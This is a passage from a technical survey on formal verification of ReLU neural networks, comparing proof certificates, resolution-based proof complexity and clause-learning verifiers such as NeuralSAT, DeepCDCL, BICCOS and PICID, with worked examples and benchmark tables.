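Bunel and colleagues had stressed what verifiers have in common. They varied the size of a small digit network and the margin by which a property holds or fails, and found that almost all methods slowed down with more inputs, wider layers and smaller margins. This suggested to them that hard properties are hard for every solver. The two findings are compatible, because verifiers can share these trends and still differ greatly on individual problems. But the test covered only 27 networks, and even there MIPplanet's times were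 erratic, possibly because Gurobi changes its strategy with the size of the problem.

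## Can clause learning give shorter proofs than any branching tree?

When a verifier that splits on ReLU phases has proved a property, its finished search tree is a proof that anyone can check without knowing how the verifier chose its splits. We can therefore compare verifiers by the shortest proof each could produce, which doesn't depend on the linear programming library or on a lucky choice of splits.

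### What a finished tree proves

In the toy network, the loose relaxation that Bunel and colleagues attribute to Reluplex lets a and b each be as large as 4. To prove y > −5, the verifier adds the constraint y ≤ −5 and splits on a. In the inactive half, a ≤ 0. The output layer requires y + a + b = 0, but the left side is at most −5 + 0 + 4 = −1, so this half contains no counterexample.

Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, guarantees a contradiction of this kind for every infeasible linear program. Some weighted sum of the constraints reduces to an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1, and the weights serve as a certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The certificates store weights only for the equations, because the sign of each variable's coefficient in the sum determines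 whether to insert that variable's upper or lower bound. The certificate for this leaf is a single weight, 1. Checking a certificate requires only multiplication, addition and comparison.

The active half needs one more step, because the linear constraints show only that b's input is at most 0. That b ≤ 0 then follows from the definition of ReLU, not from a weighted sum. Isac and colleagues record steps like this as lemmas, each with the name of the rule and a certificate for the bound that triggered it. With b ≤ 0 and a ≤ 4, the sum y + a + b is again at most −1.

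A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and the final contradiction does not depend on most of these steps. Marabou therefore keeps only two weight vectors per variable, one for each of its current bounds. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou rewrites that bound's vector so that the new bound follows directly from the original bounds, the splits and the lemmas. The vectors take space proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations, however long the run is.

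### From leaves to resolution

Each leaf rules out the phases on its path, so it yields a clause. The two leaves above give "a is active" and "a is inactive". Resolution combines such clauses. From "C or x" and "D or not x" it derives "C or D", because one of C and D must hold whichever value x has. Here C and D are both empty, so resolution derives the empty clause, which can't be true. The assumption y ≤ −5 was therefore false.

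A larger tree works the same way from the bottom up. The clauses of two sibling leaves contain opposite literals for the phase that separates them, and resolving them gives a clause about the path to their parent. Each split therefore needs at most one resolution step. *Extracting verified decision procedures* (2015) formally proves the corresponding result for DPLL, the SAT search without learning, that every run has an equivalent resolution proof no larger than the run.

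*Extended ASP tableaux and rule redundancy in normal logic programs* (2008) explains that tree-like proofs, the kind that come from branching trees, must derive a clause again from the initial clauses each time they reuse it. General resolution can reuse a derived clause any number of times without deriving it again.

The Planet run that contradicted the formal claim used this freedom when it applied "f is inactive" in both halves of the split on h. A better order of splits would have avoided the need for this reuse, but such an order may not always exist.

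### 2,048 leaves or two conflicts

To see how much repetition a bad order can cause, add ten inputs u1 to u10 to the toy network, each between −1 and 1, and ten ReLUs p_i = ReLU(u_i). Let

y = −a − b + p1 + … + p10

The new ReLUs can only raise y, so the minimum is still −4 and y > −5 still holds. Suppose the verifier uses the loose relaxation and splits on p1 to p10 before a. After each split, it recomputes the ReLUs' limits from the input region and the phases fixed so far.

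The first ten splits close no branches. Whatever phases they fix, all the p's can be 0 while a and b are both 4, so the relaxation still allows y = −8. A branch closes only after a split on a, so the verifier goes through all 2^10 phase combinations for the p's and splits each once more, giving 2^11 = 2,048 leaves. Half of the leaves repeat one contradiction and half repeat the other. With twenty extra ReLUs instead of ten, there would be more than two million leaves.

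Suppose now that the verifier analyses its conflicts, and that it has fixed all ten p's and made a inactive. The output equation is then y + a + b − p1 − … − p10 = 0, and its left side is at most −5 + 0 + 4 − 0 = −1. The bounds b ≤ 4 and p_i ≥ 0 held from the start, and y ≤ −5 is the assumption under test. Only a ≤ 0 came from a decision, so the verifier learns the clause "a is active" and jumps back to the top of the search. There a is active, so b is inactive, and the same contradiction follows without any decision, which completes the proof after two conflicts.

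This depends on which certificate the linear program returns. If p1 is active, the verifier could also derive p1 ≥ 0 from p1 = u1 and u1 ≥ 0, both of which come from the decision about p1. In the branch where all ten p's are active, a certificate that did this for every p would depend on all eleven phases, and its clause would exclude only one of the 2,048 leaves. Planet's elastic filtering and the proof analysis in PICID are meant to prevent such clauses.

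Several changes other than learning work equally well here. Starting with a split on a gives a tree with two leaves. BaBSR would choose this split, since the main term of its score is 2 for a and 0 for each p_i. Planet's triangle relaxation needs no split at all. Even the loose relaxation would be enough if the verifier also used the assumption y ≤ −5 to tighten its bounds. Then a + b would have to be at least 5, so a and b would each have to be at least 1, and both would be active, which is impossible. Learning saves work in this example only because the verifier branches and bounds badly.

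### When no order of splits helps

For some logical formulas, even the smallest tree is enormous. The survey *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (2013) credits Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson with an exponential gap between tree-like and general resolution that improved on earlier ones. They used pebbling formulas, which state that a few statements are true, that each of the others follows from two earlier ones, and that the last is false.

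In this plain form unit propagation finds the contradiction immediately. The hard version replaces each statement w by "w1 or w2". If w follows from u and v, the formula then contains four rules of the form "if u_i and v_j, then w1 or w2", one for each choice of i and j. Once "u1 or u2" and "v1 or v2" are available, six resolution steps yield "w1 or w2":

1. Combine "u1 or u2" with the two rules for v1, which gives "if v1, then w1 or w2" (two steps).
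2. Do the same with the two rules for v2 (two steps).
3. Combine both results with "v1 or v2" (two steps).

General resolution does this once for each statement, so its proof grows in proportion to the formula. But the derivation uses "u1 or u2" twice, so a tree-like proof of this kind has to derive that clause twice and the clause for u's own predecessor four times. Its length at least doubles with every level, and after thirty levels it contains over a billion copies of the same early step. The theorem covers all tree-like proofs, not just this kind, and shows that for suitably connected sets of n statements, their length is exponential in roughly n/log n.

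A solver may not find a short proof even when one exists. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) proves that resolution can reproduce any clause-learning run on n variables with at most n times as many steps, so clause learning is never much stronger than general resolution. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) credits the converse to two independent papers, one by Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche and one by Atserias, Fichte and Thurley. If a formula has a resolution proof of length L, then some CDCL run refutes it in on the order of n^4·L steps.

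With 300 variables, n^4 is about 8 billion, so the result does not guarantee short running times. It also assumes that the solver makes the right decisions and can restart as often as it needs. Whether restarts are necessary is still an open question.

The need for right decisions is the more serious condition, since no practical heuristic supplies them reliably. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley remove this condition in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014), but their guarantee covers only proofs whose clauses all stay below a fixed length. They add that, given known hardness results, nobody should expect an efficient solver to match general resolution without being given the right decisions. Their guarantee covers pebbling formulas, because the six steps above never produce a clause with more than four terms.

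### A ReLU network with the same gap

These theorems concern logical formulas, but a simple construction extends the gap to neural networks. For each variable of a formula, the network has an input z between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs, q = ReLU(z) and r = ReLU(−z). A counterexample must satisfy q + r ≥ 1 for every variable and one inequality for each clause. For example, the clause "z1 or not z2" becomes q1 + r2 ≥ 1.

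Since q + r equals |z|, every input of a counterexample must be exactly 1 or −1, which we can read as true or false. The clause inequalities then mean that the formula holds. If the formula is contradictory, the network has no counterexample and the property is true.

Suppose a verifier splits on phases and bounds with Planet's triangle relaxation, keeping the limits −1 and 1 throughout. The triangles give q ≤ (z + 1)/2 and r ≤ (1 − z)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 1, so the condition q + r ≥ 1 turns both inequalities into equalities, and q can be any number from 0 to 1. Once the verifier fixes the phase of q, q must be 1 or 0.

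To find out when a leaf closes, apply unit propagation to the clauses with the phases fixed so far:

- If it reaches a contradiction, the linear program has no solution either, because its inequalities force the same values.
- If it stops without one, every clause not yet satisfied has at least two undecided terms. Setting q = r = 1/2 for all undecided variables then satisfies every inequality, so the linear program has a solution.

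A leaf therefore closes exactly when unit propagation would find a contradiction. Each propagation step amounts to a split in which one side closes immediately, so a tree with few leaves would give a short tree-like resolution proof. Pebbling formulas have no short tree-like resolution proofs, so this verifier needs exponentially many leaves on the networks built from them, under any branching rule or search order.

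A verifier that learns clauses can construct a short proof. It can try to violate each clause of the formula in turn, solving one infeasible linear program per clause, and then combine the learned clauses using six steps per statement.

So clause learning can give exponentially shorter proofs than any tree of phase splits with this relaxation. However, the network is artificial. It was built around a formula known to be hard for trees, and a trained network may contain nothing like it. A stronger relaxation might also eliminate this difference in proof length.

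### What doesn't carry over

Some linear programming arguments have no short equivalent in resolution, so a formula that is hard for resolution need not give a network that is hard to verify. The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Haken showed in 1985 that if a formula for this principle uses separate clauses to forbid each pair of pigeons from sharing a hole, every resolution proof is exponentially long, even if it reuses clauses.

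The pigeonhole principle can also be written into a network of the kind above with a single inequality for each hole, requiring that hole's q's to add up to at most 1. Adding the inequalities for the pigeons shows that the total of all the q's is at least n + 1, while adding those for the holes shows that it is at most n. One linear program at the root is therefore enough to find the contradiction.

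Theorists account for this in SMT solvers by adding a rule to resolution that introduces any clause implied by the arithmetic. With ideal decisions and restarts, a clause-learning SMT solver can produce proofs at most polynomially longer than the shortest ones in this stronger system.

Such solvers are still limited in what their clauses can express. *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (2015) describes problems on which DPLL(T) needs exponentially many conflicts from its theory solver, and attributes this to the fixed set of inequalities used to build those conflicts. In a ReLU verifier, that set consists of the phases. The proof may need a fact such as "x1 + x2 is at most 1.5", which a clause about phases can't express.

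These theorems apply less well to splits on the input region. ReluVal's finished tree is also a proof, with a box at each leaf, but splitting the toy network's input region at x1 = 0 doesn't fix the phase of a or b. Clauses about boxes would need a new variable for every split, whereas the theorems on resolution assume a fixed list of variables. In the network built from pebbling formulas, the distinction between input splits and ReLU splits disappears, because splitting on an input z at 0 fixes the phases of both its ReLUs.

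### Which proofs verifiers write down

In 2022, Isac and colleagues had Marabou produce proofs for 113 ACAS Xu queries. Recording the proofs made verification 5.7% slower on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding them. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, in 16 of the proofs. The SMT solver cvc5 showed that each of these leaves was infeasible in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though its certificates for those leaves were wrong.

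These certificates are trees in the strict sense, because a lemma proved in one branch can't be used in another. For the network with ten extra ReLUs and the bad splitting order, the certificate would have 2,048 leaves and would prove the lemma b ≤ 0 separately in 1,024 of them.

Later work made the trees smaller or easier to trust:

- *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes lemmas that no contradiction depends on. Its best algorithm cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, and made verification 7% to 20% slower. Removing lemmas doesn't merge branches, so the 2,048 leaves would remain.
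- *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that a proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It therefore proves the property for a simplified network, and proves separately that the simplification is sound.
- Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, addressed errors in the checker itself by building a formally verified one. According to the PICID paper, it lacks support for some basic optimisations of verifiers, which has limited it to small networks.

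In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) use a proof format, APTP, that omits the Farkas weights and lists only the phases that lead to each leaf. The checker solves every leaf again with Gurobi. They argue that αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT, MN-BaB, OVAL, nnenum and Marabou can all produce such proofs because they all split on neurons and then compute bounds. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 in a leading verifier.

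An APTP proof is easy to produce, but it is weaker evidence for the formal claim than the list of tools suggests. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* gives an example with four ReLUs in which one leaf fixes only one of them, leaving eight phase patterns open. The paper describes checking a leaf as a simple linear program, but the encoding it prints keeps a 0/1 variable for each undecided ReLU, so an exact check is a MILP and may need a search of its own. Under such a check, a tree with only a root would pass for any true property, provided Gurobi could solve the whole problem, which is the trivial case that the stricter reading of bounding was meant to exclude. A checker this strong could also confirm a leaf that NeuralSAT had closed with a clause learned elsewhere in its search, and the tree would then look like plain branch-and-bound even though the run had used clause learning.

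PICID records the reuse explicitly in its proofs, which are in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers in which any step may cite any earlier step. When a subproblem fails, PICID converts the Farkas weights into a clause and writes the arithmetic as one step. CaDiCaL's learned clauses follow as resolution steps that cite the clauses they came from. For the network with ten extra ReLUs, such a proof could derive "a is active" and "a is inactive" once each and combine them, without mentioning the phases of the p's.

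| Certificate | What it stores for a failed subproblem | Reuse across branches | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2022 | Farkas weights and lemmas | No | Adds up the constraints |
| APTP | The phases on the path | No | Solves the subproblem again with Gurobi |
| PICID | A clause with its Farkas weights | Yes | Adds up the constraints in exact arithmetic |

Isac and colleagues used Carcara, an independent checker, to compare proofs from PICID and Marabou, both written in Alethe. On the ACAS Xu queries that all the tested tools solved, Carcara took an average of 395 seconds to check a Marabou proof and 114 seconds to check a PICID proof. On a set of language-model safety queries, the averages were 62 and 10 seconds. PICID's proofs are probably faster to check partly because they reuse clauses, but PICID also strips out unused lemmas, and the comparison doesn't separate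 the two effects.

NeuralSAT solved more ACAS Xu queries than PICID, but fewer of its proofs passed:

| | True properties proved | Proofs confirmed | Proofs with unproven steps | Checker ran out of time or memory | No proof generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICID, one thread | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 0 | 22 | 55 |

If a certificate fails Marabou's own test, PICID deliberately leaves that step unproven, marks it as a hole and continues. On one query from another benchmark, Marabou found a counterexample while PICID reported that none existed. PICID's proof had holes exactly where it might have gone wrong. Carcara rejected two further proofs from that benchmark outright. None of these checks covers the simplifications that PICID makes before the search.

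When PICID runs on 16 cores, it divides the query into subqueries and gives each its own SAT solver, and these solvers don't exchange clauses. On the ACAS Xu queries that every tool solved, the average checking time rose from 114 to 288 seconds. Isac and colleagues suspect that the separate solvers derive similar lemmas, which would bring back some of the repetition that PICID's format avoids. They plan to let the solvers share clauses together with their proofs.

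## What happened when clause learning was added to modern verifiers?

Planet used clause learning in 2017, but most of the faster verifiers that came later discarded information about each subproblem as soon as they closed it. Five systems published between 2023 and 2026 reintroduced clause learning. All five face the obstacle that a clause that only records a failed path can't prune anything in the tree that produced it.

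Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain this with a small example in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. Suppose a subproblem fails after the verifier has made two ReLUs, p and q, inactive. The resulting clause requires at least one of them to be active. But every other subproblem is on the other side of one of these two splits, so it already has p or q active, and the clause adds nothing. The same is true of any failed path, because two branches of a tree always assign opposite phases to the ReLU where they split.

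A clause therefore saves work only if the verifier reuses it in a different search tree or shortens it so that it also covers subproblems off the original path.

### NeuralSAT: learning with restarts

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduced NeuralSAT, which uses fast bound propagation like that in β-CROWN inside a DPLL(T) search. They argue that Reluplex and Planet lost the benefits of clause learning by handling case splits in the theory solver. This criticism is fair to Reluplex, but Planet did learn clauses, through MiniSat.

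Their worked example has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

u = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)

v = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is −u + v − 1, and the property is that it never exceeds 0. NeuralSAT proves this in four rounds:

1. The bounds allow an output of 1, so NeuralSAT makes a decision: v is inactive.
2. The output is now −u − 1, which is at most −1. NeuralSAT learns the clause "v is active" and undoes the decision.
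3. Unit propagation makes v active, so x1 + x2 is at least 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 can't be negative, and the input of u is at least 0.5. Hence u is active too. The bounds still allow an output of 0.5.
4. With both ReLUs active, the output is 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The contradiction involves both phases, but v's phase forced u's. NeuralSAT therefore leaves u out and learns "v is inactive". This contradicts the earlier clause, so the property holds.

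Round 4 shortens a clause by replacing an implied phase with the phase that implied it. Clause learning saves no work in this example, because a branch-and-bound verifier with the same bounds would split on v once and close both halves.

Clauses become more useful after a restart. NeuralSAT restarts when it detects that the search is stuck, and like Planet, it keeps its learned clauses. The new search tree follows different paths from the old one, so even a clause that records a whole path may rule out part of the new tree.

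Duong and colleagues report that learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified by 53% on one hard benchmark. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of learning, since restarts can also help by leading to a better order of splits. NeuralSAT also clearly beat Marabou, which Duong and colleagues note didn't learn clauses, but the two verifiers compute their bounds differently too.

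### DeepCDCL: shortening clauses in the background

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEPCDCL*, combined Marabou with Z3, which they used as a SAT solver. They shortened clauses by elastic filtering, as Planet does. Each round requires solving another linear program, and they found this often took a lot of time.

DeepCDCL therefore runs the filtering on separate threads. When a solver thread closes a path, it records the whole path as a clause, adds the path to a shared pool and keeps searching. Analysis threads take the most recent paths from the pool and look for a smaller set of phases that causes the contradiction. At the start of each loop, every solver thread collects the newly available clauses.

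The filtering uses the network's initial constraints, but Marabou may have closed the path using tighter bounds that it computed after the splits. The initial constraints can therefore still have a solution with every phase on the path fixed, in which case ordinary elastic filtering would tighten one phase after another without finding a conflict. DeepCDCL avoids this by first imposing all the phases at once. If a solution remains, it stops filtering that path. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find a smaller set of conflicting phases.

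The tests gave both verifiers 20 threads:

| | ACAS Xu | Digit classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| True properties solved, compared with Marabou | 47 more | 4 more |
| False properties solved, compared with Marabou | 2 more | 6 fewer |
| Largest speedup | 205 times | 1,478 times |

DeepCDCL was not tested with learning switched off, and it also differs from Marabou in splitting the input region a limited number of times and using simpler data structures for backtracking. Input splitting works particularly well on ACAS Xu, as the BaBSB experiments showed. The gain was much smaller on digit classifiers, where input splitting helps little, which suggests that input splitting accounts for a good part of the ACAS Xu result.

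A case study on one digit query gives better evidence that clauses matter. Marabou explored 179 states, and DeepCDCL explored 17. DeepCDCL found that neuron a can't be active, and that neuron b can't be active while a is inactive, so b must be inactive. With b inactive, neuron c can't be active. But a and c can't both be inactive, which completes the proof.

The same four facts also fit into an ordinary search tree with seven nodes. If a verifier splits on a, then b, then c, each fact closes one leaf. Learning made up for Marabou's poor split order here, much as it did on the toy network with ten extra ReLUs.

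Liu and colleagues attribute DeepCDCL's weaker results on false properties to how it searches. Once it enters a subtree without a counterexample, it stays there until it has proved that none exists, whereas Marabou's threads cover more of the search space.

### BICCOS: clauses as cutting planes

Zhou and colleagues' BICCOS adds learning to αβ-CROWN, a verifier that runs on GPUs. BICCOS builds on GCP-CROWN, an earlier extension of β-CROWN that can use cutting planes without a linear programming solver. GCP-CROWN gives each cutting plane a non-negative multiplier. Any such multipliers produce a valid lower bound, so the verifier can improve them with a few gradient steps on the GPU and stop at any point.

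GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver. This works for small networks, but on the image classifiers in the cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks, CPLEX couldn't solve even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts for GCP-CROWN to add to β-CROWN.

BICCOS instead makes cuts from failed subproblems. Let P be the set of neurons that the failed path made active and N the set that it made inactive. As in the big-M encoding, δ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Now count how many neurons agree with the path:

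(sum of δ over P) + (sum of 1 − δ over N)

This equals |P| + |N| only if every phase matches. All other patterns have at least one mismatch, so the count must be at most |P| + |N| − 1. Rearranging gives the cut:

(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1

On the toy network, excluding "a and b both active" gives δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1, and excluding "both inactive" gives δ_a + δ_b ≥ 1.

A SAT solver can use the clause behind such a cut only once all but one of its phases are known, but the cut can tighten a bound earlier. Suppose the only upper limits on a and b in a relaxation of the toy network are a ≤ 4δ_a and b ≤ 4δ_b. The relaxation then allows a + b = 8. Adding δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1 lowers the maximum of a + b to 4, which proves y > −5 before the verifier has fixed either phase.

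The original GCP-CROWN formula had no term for the 0/1 variable of a neuron that the search had already split, which could make a learned cut wrong. Suppose BICCOS has learned that neuron f can't be active while neuron g is inactive. The cut is δ_f − δ_g ≤ 0. In a subproblem where g is active, δ_g is 1, so the cut should become δ_f ≤ 1, which excludes nothing. If δ_g dropped out, the cut would instead read δ_f ≤ 0 and wrongly exclude the case where both neurons are active. The verifier might then "prove" a false property.

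One remedy is to rewrite every cut for every subproblem, but this takes time because each subproblem has different splits. Zhou and colleagues instead change the formula so that a split neuron contributes its coefficient in the cut as a constant if it is active, and nothing if it is inactive. All subproblems can then share one list of cuts.

BICCOS uses the bounds it has already computed to choose which phases to drop from a failed path. It keeps every phase whose multiplier is positive, since that phase contributed to the bound. It ranks the others by how much the lower bound rose when the search introduced them, tentatively drops the lowest-ranked ones, and recomputes the bound without them. If the subproblem still fails, the remaining phases give a shorter and stronger cut. The method allows repeated rounds, but the experiments used only one, and only in the first 40 iterations of the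 search.

BICCOS also merges cuts, deriving δ_f ≤ 0 from δ_f + δ_g ≤ 1 and δ_f − δ_g ≤ 0. MiniSat made the same deduction in the Planet run that refuted the formal claim, so BICCOS performs some resolution steps without a SAT solver.

β-CROWN leans slightly toward depth-first search because that uses memory more efficiently. BICCOS searches breadth-first because failures near the root involve fewer phases and yield cuts that apply more widely. It can also grow several small trees with different splits before the main search, share cuts among them, and then keep only the tree it has expanded most often.

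### Measuring the learned cuts

Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS on the same hardware with the same branching heuristic. The basic version of BICCOS, without CPLEX cuts or multiple trees, is close to β-CROWN with learning switched on. The percentages below are shares of instances proved, and the other columns are averages:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Basic BICCOS | Time, β-CROWN → BICCOS | Subproblems, β-CROWN → BICCOS |
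|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 3.5 → 5.6 s | 3,145 → 3,331 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% | 5.2 → 4.9 s | 63,810 → 18,614 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 0.8 → 7.0 s | 1,566 → 26,609 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 6.4 → 8.2 s | 18,106 → 9,804 |
| cifar100 (2024) | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 15.5 → 12.7 s | 1,886 → 1,465 |
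| tinyimagenet (2024) | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 28.9 → 13.9 s | 907 → 903 |

Basic BICCOS proved more instances than β-CROWN on every benchmark, although GCP-CROWN did slightly better on CIFAR CNN-A-Adv. On the MNIST network, BICCOS verified every image for which attacks had not found a counterexample. Most of the gain probably comes from the cuts, since the switch from depth-first to breadth-first search should matter little for true properties. BICCOS used surprisingly few cuts, on average between about 90 and 170 per hard instance.

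The averages for time and subproblems are harder to interpret. On CNN-A-Mix-4, BICCOS visited 17 times as many subproblems on average as β-CROWN, perhaps because its average includes hard instances that β-CROWN never finished and β-CROWN's doesn't. On tinyimagenet, the time fell by half but the number of subproblems stayed the same, so pruning doesn't obviously explain the speedup.

On the small networks of the oval22 benchmark, the CPLEX cuts helped far more than the learned ones. They raised the share of instances proved from 66.7% to 83.3%, compared with 73.3% for basic BICCOS. Using both reached 86.7%. Tighter general-purpose relaxations may therefore help more than learning from failures when a MILP solver can handle the network.

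The multiple trees contributed less than the paper's text implies. Zhou and colleagues write that multiple trees significantly improve performance, and cite 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv. In their table, the version with multiple trees reached 52.5%, and the 54.5% belongs to an automatic configuration that can also add CPLEX cuts. Across the table's ten benchmarks, multiple trees raised the share of instances proved on two, lowered it on four and left it unchanged on the other four.

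In a separate test that removed the GPU from the comparison, Zhou and colleagues passed BICCOS's cuts to a MILP solver and compared it with Venus2, a verifier that gives a MILP solver cuts based on dependencies between neurons. The solver with BICCOS's cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, so the cuts are useful without GPU bound propagation, although BICCOS needed it to find them.

### PICID: reading a clause off a proof

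Elastic filtering shortens a clause by solving extra linear programs, and BICCOS does so by computing extra bounds. PICID gets a shorter clause from a proof that Marabou has already produced.

Marabou's Farkas weights already determine which upper and lower bounds a contradiction uses. PICID checks where each of these bounds came from:

- If a bound belongs to the original query, PICID ignores it.
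- If a decision introduced the bound, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause.
- If Marabou derived the bound in a lemma about a ReLU, PICID opens the lemma's proof and treats the bounds it finds there in the same way.

Suppose PICID is checking y > −5 on the toy network and has made ReLU a active, along with an irrelevant ReLU, c. As in the earlier proof, the contradiction uses the limits on y and a and the lemma b ≤ 0. The limits belong to the original query, and PICID traces the lemma back to the decision to make a active. PICID therefore learns the clause "a is inactive", which does not include c.

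A lemma's proof may use only bounds that Marabou derived earlier, so the tracing always ends. PICID also looks for lemmas that the proof doesn't need, and it stores each lemma's clause so that it traces each lemma only once. If CaDiCaL requests the reason for an implied phase, PICID uses the same procedure to trace the lemma with which Marabou fixed that phase, and returns the decisions responsible.

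CaDiCaL then uses the clauses in the ordinary way, for unit propagation and backjumping. Isac and colleagues compared single-threaded PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format:

| Benchmark | Queries | True properties proved, Marabou → PICID | Counterexamples found, Marabou → PICID | Mean time on shared true properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 → 95 | 40 → 42 | 522 → 226 s |
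| Language-model safety | 1,080 | 202 → 246 | 578 → 620 | 94 → 19 s |
| Digit classifiers | 540 | 165 → 209 | 36 → 25 | 343 → 75 s |

"Shared" here means the properties that every tested tool solved. On those, PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times as fast as Marabou.

This comparison is closer to an ablation than the one between NeuralSAT and Marabou, because both programs use Marabou for the arithmetic. But PICID also replaces Marabou's search with CaDiCaL's and chooses splits partly based on recent conflicts. On the digit classifiers, PICID found 11 fewer counterexamples. A valid clause never excludes a counterexample, so the new search order or the extra work of learning must be responsible. Running PICID with its clauses used only to choose splits would help separate these effects, but Isac and colleagues report no such run and don't give the number of subproblems.

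### Carrying clauses to the next query

People often run a verifier on a series of related queries about the same network. For example, to find the largest change to an image that leaves its label intact, they test one size after another. Verifiers normally start from scratch each time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the clauses learned in earlier queries and use them to prune the search trees of later ones.

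A clause stays valid if the new query is a refinement of the old one, meaning that the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of bad outputs lies inside the old set. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so a combination of phases that allowed no counterexample before allows none now.

On the toy network, a search for outputs with y ≤ −3 yields the clause that a and b can't both be active, because y would then be 0. The clause remains valid in a search for y ≤ −3.5, or in a smaller input box. It isn't valid in a search for y ≤ 0, where an input such as (1, −1) is a counterexample at which both ReLUs can count as active.

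The implementation adds CaDiCaL to Marabou, which still controls the search. After propagating bounds at a node, Marabou passes the current phases to CaDiCaL, which checks them against the stored clauses. If the phases conflict with a clause, Marabou drops the node. If the clauses imply further phases, Marabou adds them to its constraints.

Elsaleh and colleagues record the failed path itself and describe no step for shortening it. They only skip a new clause if a stored one already covers it. By Zhou and colleagues' argument such clauses are useless within the query that produced them, so any benefit should come from reuse. That makes this the cleanest on-and-off comparison of the five, since the verifier is otherwise the same:

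| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded per task | Deductions from clauses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change to a digit image | 160 solved, 315.6 s | 185 solved, 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Spacecraft docking, splitting the input region | 489 solved, 84.1 s | 491 solved, 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic sign's label | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

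The first task uses binary search, so the allowed change can grow or shrink from one query to the next, and each query inherits clauses only from queries that allowed larger changes. In the docking task, Marabou first tries to verify a whole region within five seconds. If it runs out of time, it cuts the region in half, and both halves inherit its clauses. This lets a verifier combine input splits with clauses about phases, which is awkward to do within a single DPLL(T) search.

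In the traffic-sign task, a query inherits clauses from the previous query only if that attempt failed, because the new query then fixes more pixels and is a refinement. After a success, the next query tests different pixels. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced clauses that a later query could reuse, and the table covers just those 70.

Most clauses were never useful. The digit task had one deduction for every 13 clauses, and the traffic-sign task had one for every 40. In the docking task, however, the average time halved with fewer than two deductions per query. One deduction near the root can remove a large subtree, and in this task it may also let Marabou finish within the time limit and avoid another split.

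### Single conflicts and large batches

A CDCL solver works on one partial assignment at a time. It learns a clause from each contradiction before it makes its next decision, so the clause can influence the rest of the search. GPU verifiers get their speed from bounding many subproblems at once. BICCOS splits a batch of subproblems, bounds all the parts together and only then learns cuts from those that failed, which is too late to help with the rest of the batch.

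The toy network with extra ReLUs shows when this delay matters. Suppose a verifier uses the loose relaxation and splits on all ten extra ReLUs before splitting on a. A CDCL verifier then makes 11 decisions before its first conflict. If it shortens the clause well, one more round of bounding completes the proof, for 12 rounds in all. A breadth-first verifier with batches of 256 also needs 12 rounds, because it processes each of the first nine levels in a single batch.

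With twenty extra ReLUs, the CDCL verifier needs 22 rounds. The batch verifier needs more than 4,000 because it works through about a million subproblems before it first splits on *a* and reaches a failure. Hundreds of other failures occur at the same time and yield the same two clauses. A good branching rule would avoid the problem by splitting on *a* first, and BICCOS's multiple trees offer some protection because one of them might do so.

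Parallel CPU verifiers have a milder form of the same conflict. DeepCDCL's threads share clauses through a pool, so each thread may work for a while without the latest ones. PICID's parallel workers don't share clauses.

Learning also takes time. In BICCOS, shortening the cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances, and growing multiple trees adds another 2 to 10 seconds. An easy instance that β-CROWN would solve immediately can therefore take longer with BICCOS. On a hard instance, the extra time is worthwhile if the cuts remove enough subproblems before time runs out.

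### Why competition rankings don't isolate learning

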